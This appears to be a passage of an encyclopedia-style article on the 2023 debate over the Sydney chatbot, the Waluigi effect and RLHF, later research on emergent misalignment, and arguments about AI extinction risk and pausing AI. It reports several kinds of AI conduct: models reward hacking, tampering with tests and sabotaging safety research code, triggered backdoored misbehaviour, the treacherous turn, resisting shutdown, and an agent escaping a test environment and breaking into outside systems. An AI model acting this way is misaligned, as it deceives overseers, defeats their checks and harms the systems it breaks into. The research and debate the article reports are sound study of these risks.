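Nardo argued that RLHF could not remove a hostile character that hides its hostility, because human raters reward its polite answers as much as sincere ones. Nardo added that RLHF might make the problem worse, citing experiments by Perez and colleagues in which models with more RLHF training more often expressed a wish not to be shut down. Nardo concluded that RLHF was "irreparably inadequate" as a solution to alignment.

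Readers of both Nardo's post and *AI #3* objected that RLHF breaks the premise. They argued that a model simulates the people who wrote its training text because it was rewarded for matching that text. RLHF rewards it for something else, so there is no reason to expect the model to remain a pure simulator. Nardo answered that the model still simulates characters after RLHF, some of them deceptive. One critic asked how RLHF could strengthen a deceptive character that never revealed itself during training, since it would earn no more reward than a sincere one. Nardo imagined a thousand characters, with RLHF eliminating those that misbehaved until the rest learned to hide. The critic replied that training doesn't work like that, and another commenter added that it adjusts a single model rather than selecting from a population.

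A third commenter offered a more concrete mechanism. Part of a network might produce good behaviour on every input that occurs in training and the opposite on some input that never does. RLHF would leave the opposite behaviour untouched because nothing in training would trigger it. The commenter had found parts of this mechanism in small models, including one that became incompetent when an extra input moved far from its training value. But somebody pointed out that Nardo's explanation needed a model to use its skill for bad ends, not to lose it.

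Sydney is also an awkward example for Nardo's argument. If Gwern was right, the hostile chatbot had no RLHF, and ChatGPT, which did, was much harder to turn nasty. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its makers' rules, did show that users can still elicit unwanted behaviour after RLHF, but that is a weaker claim than saying RLHF makes the behaviour worse.

### Experiments on hidden characters

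The most striking later evidence came almost two years after the post, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Researchers now use the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

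In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a security class. The broad misalignment almost disappeared, so the code alone could not have caused it. It mattered what sort of assistant would write such code in that situation, which is roughly what simulator theory predicts. In another version, the model misbehaved only when a trigger phrase was present. This shows that a model can have a hidden hostile character of the kind Nardo described, but the researchers had put the trigger there themselves.

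In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI compared such a model's internal activity before and after the bad training. They found several patterns linked to misaligned characters. The most important one responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" pattern made a model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. This is good evidence that models store characters learned from their training text and can switch between them.

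Two other findings from the same work count against Nardo's explanation. First, emergent misalignment also occurred in models that had never had safety training. The Waluigi effect is supposed to come from training for good behaviour, but the bad character was easy to reach without it. Second, a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour, so the hostile state was not hard to leave through further training, though this doesn't show whether it is hard to leave within a conversation.

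The best support for the claim that traits are complex but their reversal is simple comes from Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The researchers prompted two small open-weight models to behave in an evil way and then in the opposite way, and subtracted each model's average internal activity in the second case from that in the first. The difference is a direction in the model's activity. Adding it made the model more evil, and subtracting it made the model less so. The same method worked for flattery and for making up facts. A change of sign can therefore reverse a complicated trait, as Nardo supposed. But the experiment did not compare models before and after training for good behaviour, so it doesn't show whether such training makes the reversal more likely.

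Nardo's pessimism about RLHF has held up better than the proposed mechanism. MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it in Anthropic's real coding environments, where cheating was rewarded. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to reason about hiding its goals, and it tried to sabotage safety research code in 12% of tests. RLHF with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting helped most, cutting the wider misalignment by 75–90% even though the model kept cheating. As with the security class, the model seems to have been less likely to learn to be a bad character when it had an innocent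 reason for what it did.

*The Assistant Axis*, by Lu, Gallagher, Michala and colleagues (2026), comes closest to testing the claim about long conversations. They mapped the internal activity of three open-weight models while the models played 275 characters, and found that the characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the usual helpful assistant. The models stayed close to the assistant in long conversations about coding. They drifted away from it in emotional conversations and in philosophical ones about what AI is, which is similar to what happened with Roose. But how close a model was to the assistant in each reply depended mainly on the user's latest message, and much less on how close it had been before. This counts against the idea that the model gets trapped in a hostile state. The models also drifted towards a variety of characters, some mystical or theatrical, and not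 specifically towards the assistant's opposite.

### Claims of consciousness

Mowshowitz thought Bing was not conscious, but he also suggested that if a company can't stop its chatbot from claiming to be conscious, it has not aligned the chatbot well enough to offer it to the public. Readers suggested names for the rule, including "Mindblind Mandate". ChatGPT already seemed to meet it, at least when no one was trying to make it fail. Microsoft took about three hours to fix the exchange that had prompted the idea. Mowshowitz was "unironically giddy" about this because it showed that the company could notice such problems and respond quickly.

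The rule tests whether a company can control its model, and it makes sense as a minimum standard. A company that cannot stop its model from producing one unwanted sentence probably cannot stop it from doing something dangerous. But the three-hour fix also shows that the test is easy to pass, since a developer can suppress talk of consciousness without changing anything else about the model.

Passing might also make a model less honest. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) altered internal features of a Llama model associated with deception and role-play. The model claimed to have experiences more often when they suppressed these features and less often when they strengthened them. This suggests that a trained denial of experience can be as much a performance as the claim it replaces. It is not evidence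 that the model was conscious, because its training text is full of people describing their experiences.

### Writing for future models

The second proposal was a response to commentators who kept writing that anyone who truly believed AI would kill everybody ought to turn to violence. Mowshowitz told them to stop, partly because every future language model would be trained on what they wrote. He added that he was not calling for any censorship.

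Gwern had already made a similar point, that any later model trained on internet text would be trained on thousands of articles and posts about Sydney and might learn to play the character. Bing's chatbot could do this without retraining, because it searched the web. In von Hagen's case, it found his tweets about its rules and then wrote a reply that treated him as an enemy. Gwern later collected reports of Sydney-like outbursts from other companies' models, but such anecdotes cannot show that the articles caused the outbursts.

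Controlled experiments have since shown that the effect exists. Hu, Wright, Denison and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on invented documents about Anthropic's model Claude. One set described Claude as a habitual cheat, the other described it as a model that never cheats, and neither contained examples of cheating to copy. Models trained on the first set became more prone to flattery and deceptive reasoning, and occasionally tampered with the tests meant to check their code. Companies' usual further training removed the worst of this behaviour.

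Tice, Radmard, Ratnam and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying the amount of training text about good and bad AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened both effects but did not erase them.

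This supports Mowshowitz's general claim, and it is consistent with his refusal to call for censorship, since the large improvement came from adding text about good AI. But the researchers wrote their documents for the experiment and supplied them in bulk, so the result is much stronger evidence of what a developer can do by choosing the training text than of the influence of any one person's posts.

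## How likely did commentators think catastrophe was, and what did they want done?

Sydney could make threats but had little means of carrying them out. Mowshowitz worried more about later systems that might be able to. He used the name NotKillEveryoneism for the concern that AI could kill all humans, to distinguish it from concern about offensive or false output. He replied at length to Scott Aaronson, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who was spending a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety (Filan 2023).

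### Aaronson's 2%

Aaronson wrote that he might accept a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the risk from AI, and Mowshowitz asked him why it was so low.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson replied that the probability depended heavily on the question. Even before AI, he had put the chance of some existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, because of dangers such as nuclear war and runaway climate change. He also expected AI to play some part in any such catastrophe, because it would soon be part of everything. But he put the chance of the generative-AI race playing "a central causal role" in human extinction at only about 2%.

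Aaronson's 2% covers all futures, including those in which nobody builds a dangerously capable AI. Mowshowitz pointed out that the risk must be higher if somebody does build one. If the chance of somebody building one were 50%, for example, a 2% risk overall would mean a 4% risk in the futures where it happens. Mowshowitz preferred to ask how likely it is that everybody dies by 2050 because of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any mental work a person can), assuming somebody builds it before then. He did not think a careful person could answer 1%.

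Aaronson's first reason for calm was, by his own account, emotional. Fear of a powerful alien mind that has so far done no harm reminded him of the school bullies and officials who had tried to hold back clever children like him. Mowshowitz thanked him for his candour and took the comparison literally. He imagined a real alien that has been helpful so far and is growing cleverer by the day, and whose growth people can stop now but soon won't be able to. He thought there was some chance it would stay friendly, but nowhere near 98%.

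Aaronson's second reason was that he doubted the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The usual example is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. Aaronson granted that such an agent was possible, but thought somebody would normally have to work to separate intelligence from good goals. Playing on the geometric meaning of "orthogonal" (at right angles), he joked that he believed at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He argued that education has improved what people want as well as their power to get it. He offered the Second World War as a test, since most of the best scientists despised Hitler and many of them helped the Allies win.

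Mowshowitz replied that the thesis is only that such agents can exist, and that a correlation between intelligence and goodness in humans does not refute it. He thought the correlation was weak in any case, since many of history's worst villains were clever and well read, and intellectuals had judged the Soviet Union much less well than they judged the Nazis. He asked whether any level of intelligence would lead Aaronson to trust a person with absolute power.

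Aaronson had already conceded that a capable system with bad goals could exist. He and Mowshowitz disagreed about how easily training could produce one. Mowshowitz had the better argument on that question, because Aaronson's evidence came from humans, who share an evolved capacity for sympathy. Mowshowitz endorsed an essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who argued that human kindness depends on details of our ancestors' lives and brains that an AI need not share. The later experiments on emergent misalignment also suggest that separating ability from good behaviour can take little effort.

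Aaronson also suggested that a powerful AI might have several goals, or changeable ones, as ChatGPT seems to. He thought that if one of them were the pursuit of wisdom, it would rule out killing people for paperclips. Mowshowitz answered that a system scored on whichever of two goals it meets less well still has a single goal, with a more complicated score. He added that no one knew how to build an AI that would let people change its goals. His first answer assumes that the AI maximises a score, which Aaronson doubted, but the second holds either way. Even granting all of Aaronson's premises, Mowshowitz put the risk at perhaps 25% if such an AI came to exist.

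He called the danger of trusting a helpful but still weak AI the "sharp left turn", but a reader pointed out that he meant the "treacherous turn". In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while people can still stop it, because that serves its real aims, and turns on them once they can't. In a sharp left turn, the AI's abilities carry over to situations unlike its training, but its good behaviour does not. This involves no deception, so a perfect lie detector, which might catch a treacherous turn in advance, would find nothing beforehand.

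Mowshowitz much preferred another of Aaronson's arguments, that AI might also prevent a catastrophe. Aaronson gave the race a similar or even higher chance of playing a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". Mowshowitz agreed that people should weigh the two risks in the same way, and thought 2% was a reasonable or even low estimate for the chance of rescue. That would cancel out a 2% risk of catastrophe but would not come close to offsetting a 25% risk, particularly as a slower race might still bring most of the benefit.

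### Betting civilisation

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Aaronson by comparing new technologies to Kelly bets. The Kelly criterion is a rule for how much to stake on a favourable bet that a gambler can make again and again:

f* = p − (1 − p)/b

Here *p* is the chance of winning, *b* is the profit per dollar staked, and *f\** is the share of her money that the gambler should stake. Suppose she has $1,000 and can bet at even odds (*b* = 1) on a coin flip that she wins 60% of the time. The formula gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so she stakes $200. If she stakes a fifth of her money each time and wins six bets out of ten, she finishes with about $1,223. If she stakes everything each time, her average result after ten bets is about $6,190, but she has only a 0.6% chance of winning all ten and finishing with $1,024,000, and otherwise she finishes with nothing.

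Alexander thought most technologies were good bets because the world could survive losing them. If a reactor or a drug goes wrong, people may die, but the survivors can learn from it and try something else. Developing a technology that could kill everyone means betting everything. The chance of surviving *n* such bets is the chance of surviving one, raised to the *n*th power.

| Risk of ruin in each bet | Chance of surviving 10 bets | Chance of surviving 50 bets |
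|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.1% | almost none |

At Aaronson's 2%, civilisation would be more likely than not to have perished after 35 bets.

Mowshowitz accepted the comparison but worried that it hid a disagreement about probability. As he described it, all three would hold off on AGI if the risk were 10% and go ahead if it were 1%, while still trying to lower it. Aaronson thought the risk was about 2%, and the other two thought it was at least ten times that.

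The formula supports Mowshowitz's caveat. Even with a 99% chance of winning and an unlimited prize, *f\** does not exceed 0.99, so a strict follower of Kelly would refuse to stake everything, however small the risk. Someone who would go ahead at a 1% risk but wait at 10% is using a different rule, in which the decision depends on the size of the risk.

Some of Alexander's readers objected that AI research is a long series of small bets, and that people can stop when one goes badly. That would help if early failures gave warning of later ones, but in a treacherous turn the early bets all appear to go well. Another reader argued that refusing to build AI was the true all-or-nothing bet, but that decision, unlike extinction, can be reversed later.

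### Surveys of researchers

Mowshowitz cited a survey by Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, as evidence that experts' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 5% to 10%. The range comes from two questions that Grace and her colleagues put to different groups of machine-learning researchers in 2022. One group gave a median 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The other group gave a median 10% chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI.

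The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The figures are rough, since the groups may have differed by chance, or naming a cause may have made the danger easier to imagine.

Mowshowitz also wrote, wrongly, that very few experts were below 2%. A quarter of the researchers answered 0% to a third question, about the chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction. Nearly half answered 10% or more. The median was 5%, which the article *Generative AI* gave as the typical answer.

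Grace and her colleagues ran a larger survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023, and the medians for the first two questions were again 5% and 10%. Only about one in six of the people they invited answered each survey, and people who know how to train a neural network are not necessarily good forecasters. The surveys show that Aaronson's estimate was unremarkable among researchers and that Mowshowitz's was high, though Mowshowitz's was conditional on somebody building AGI and the survey questions were not.

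### Hanson's economic history

The economist Robin Hanson thought people worried about AI were ignoring history. In *AI risk again*, Hanson (2023) argued that if past trends continue, the world economy, which doubles about every 15 years, will go through a transition some time in the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, and afterwards the economy would double every few months. At a doubling every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year. He thought AI was the most likely cause, as farming and industry had caused earlier transitions.

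He expected people to control AI about as well as they control large organisations, which he regarded as superintelligent compared with any one person. Managers already take more than owners would like, but competition keeps the loss tolerable. He thought AIs might take two or four times as much, and a few AI ventures might suffer something like a coup, but humans as a whole would still do well in a fast-growing economy of many ventures.

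Hanson thought people were worried about "foom", in which one small project suddenly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. For that to happen, he said, the project would have to keep its discovery from every competitor, and its AI would have to be far better at almost everything, able to manage its own enormous growth, and an agent with its own plans. The AI's goals would also have to go badly wrong without its makers noticing in time. Hanson granted that all this was logically possible but could not see why so many people thought it likely.

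Mowshowitz called this an excellent statement of Hanson's position and wanted to see Hanson debate Eliezer Yudkowsky again. Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, had argued with Hanson at length years before. Mowshowitz answered Hanson later in *AI #3*, though not point by point. He agreed with another writer that humans will lose control of the future once other entities are better than them at almost everything. The closest precedent he could find was the evolution of *Homo sapiens*, which he said "did not exactly bode well for incumbents".

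The dispute therefore depends on which precedent fits. Farming and industry gave some humans power over others, while AGI could give power to something that isn't human. Hanson's list is a good reason to doubt that one project will overtake the world in a few days, but catastrophe does not require that. Responding to a later Hanson essay, one LessWrong reader noted in *Linkpost What are reasonable AI fears by Robin Hanson 2023* (2023) that many people's fears involve slow change without a sudden takeoff, or "foom". Hanson's reply to the slower version assumes that AIs would take only a few times as much as managers do now, and he offered little evidence for that limit.

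### Andreessen on motives

Marc Andreessen mocked the idea of AI risk on Twitter. Mowshowitz reconstructed his reasoning as several short arguments. One was that AI risk would justify authoritarian government, which is bad, so AI is not risky. Another was that people talk about AI risk because they want authoritarian government. These are an opponent's paraphrases, and Andreessen might not have accepted them.

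Mowshowitz wrote that if stopping a comet required a world government, people might reasonably suspect the officials who announced the comet, but they should then get a telescope and look. He added that most of the people he knew who feared AI disliked government intervention and would love to learn they were wrong. Many of them, he wrote, would rather accept a substantial chance of everyone dying than a permanent global tyranny.

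A stronger version of Andreessen's point is that if the only effective remedy is a world government with the power to search every data centre, the remedy could itself be a catastrophe, and that potential harm should be weighed too. Mowshowitz largely agreed. He praised Andreessen for admitting that such measures might be necessary in some possible worlds, and thought nobody could be confident enough that ours was one of them.

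He also answered the claim that AI is "just math" by saying that people and the universe are too, so the description does not settle whether something is dangerous. He responded to the claim that a language model only produces words by saying that words can persuade people, run as computer code and operate websites.

Elsewhere Mowshowitz was responding to Andreessen's tone. He called Andreessen a "Well-Known Troll", replied to a joke about superpowers with a long aside on Marvel comics, and accused him of knowing better than he let on. Mowshowitz was guessing at Andreessen's motives, though he had objected to such guesses about worried people. But he was right to complain that Andreessen had not yet explained why AI would be safe. Andreessen made his case that June in a 7,000-word manifesto, which *Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I* (Gordon, 2023) described as an attack on "doomers".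 Andreessen argued that AI has no evolved drive to survive, because it is code that people build and control. That is a real argument, but an AI could resist being switched off without any such drive, because being switched off would prevent it from finishing its task.

Mowshowitz also rejected violence, which some critics said his beliefs implied, because he thought it would only make things worse. He had seen no real calls for it from people worried about AI, only questions and insinuations from others, which he considered an attempt to make the worried people look like terrorists. The critics' inference fails because believing in a danger is no reason to do something that would increase it.

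### Pausing and licensing AI

One of Andreessen's targets was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models. *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, which Marcus wrote with the Canadian politician Michelle Rempel Garner, had proposed a compromise between leaving companies alone and banning AI research. Governments would let research continue under rules but pause large-scale releases, such as chatbots for hundreds of millions of people, until a safety framework was in place. Marcus and Rempel Garner compared this to drug trials, which start small and grow only as evidence of safety builds up. Their reasons included Sydney, misinformation, plagiarism, and a science-fiction publisher that had stopped taking submissions because it was flooded with machine-written stories. Marcus took the idea to the US Congress in May 2023, asking for a regulator like the Food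 and Drug Administration (FDA).

Mowshowitz thought the article was "quite bad". He considered the immediate effects of chatbots clearly good on balance, and said a publisher could solve its problem by charging unknown writers a $20 deposit, refundable for decent work. He thought Hanson's dismissive reply was mostly fair. In his essay that week, Hanson had warned that fear tends to stop technologies when people only meant to slow them, citing nuclear power as his main example.

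Yet Mowshowitz said he would be happy to see a pause on distribution, because it would slow the development and funding of AI. He expected the regulators running it to write rules that were "horribly confused, mangled, botched, captured and selectively enforced", and believed the FDA had caused many deaths during the Covid pandemic. He and Hanson both expected regulation to stifle AI, which Hanson considered a drawback, but Mowshowitz thought AI might be the one field where this was partly a benefit.

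His position is consistent, but a pause on releases is a clumsy way to achieve what he wants. It reduces companies' income and gives them less reason to hurry, but it does not stop them from training a dangerous model. Later that month more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders went further and called for a six-month halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4 (Goudarzi, 2023). Aaronson (2023) would not take a side, writing in *Quips are what I've got* that he had no belief system with which to decide such a question. In May the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among more than 350 people who signed a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but did not commit anyone to a pause.

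On 21 July 2026 US Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would set up tests for the most advanced models before deployment, as Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) noted. These tests resemble the drug trials that Marcus and Rempel Garner had in mind, though both would have started with a pause and cared most about how many people a system reached. Mowshowitz's objection to the FDA would apply to any agency that ran such tests.

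OpenAI announced the same day that one of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. The agent had used an unreleased internal prototype, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the break-in.
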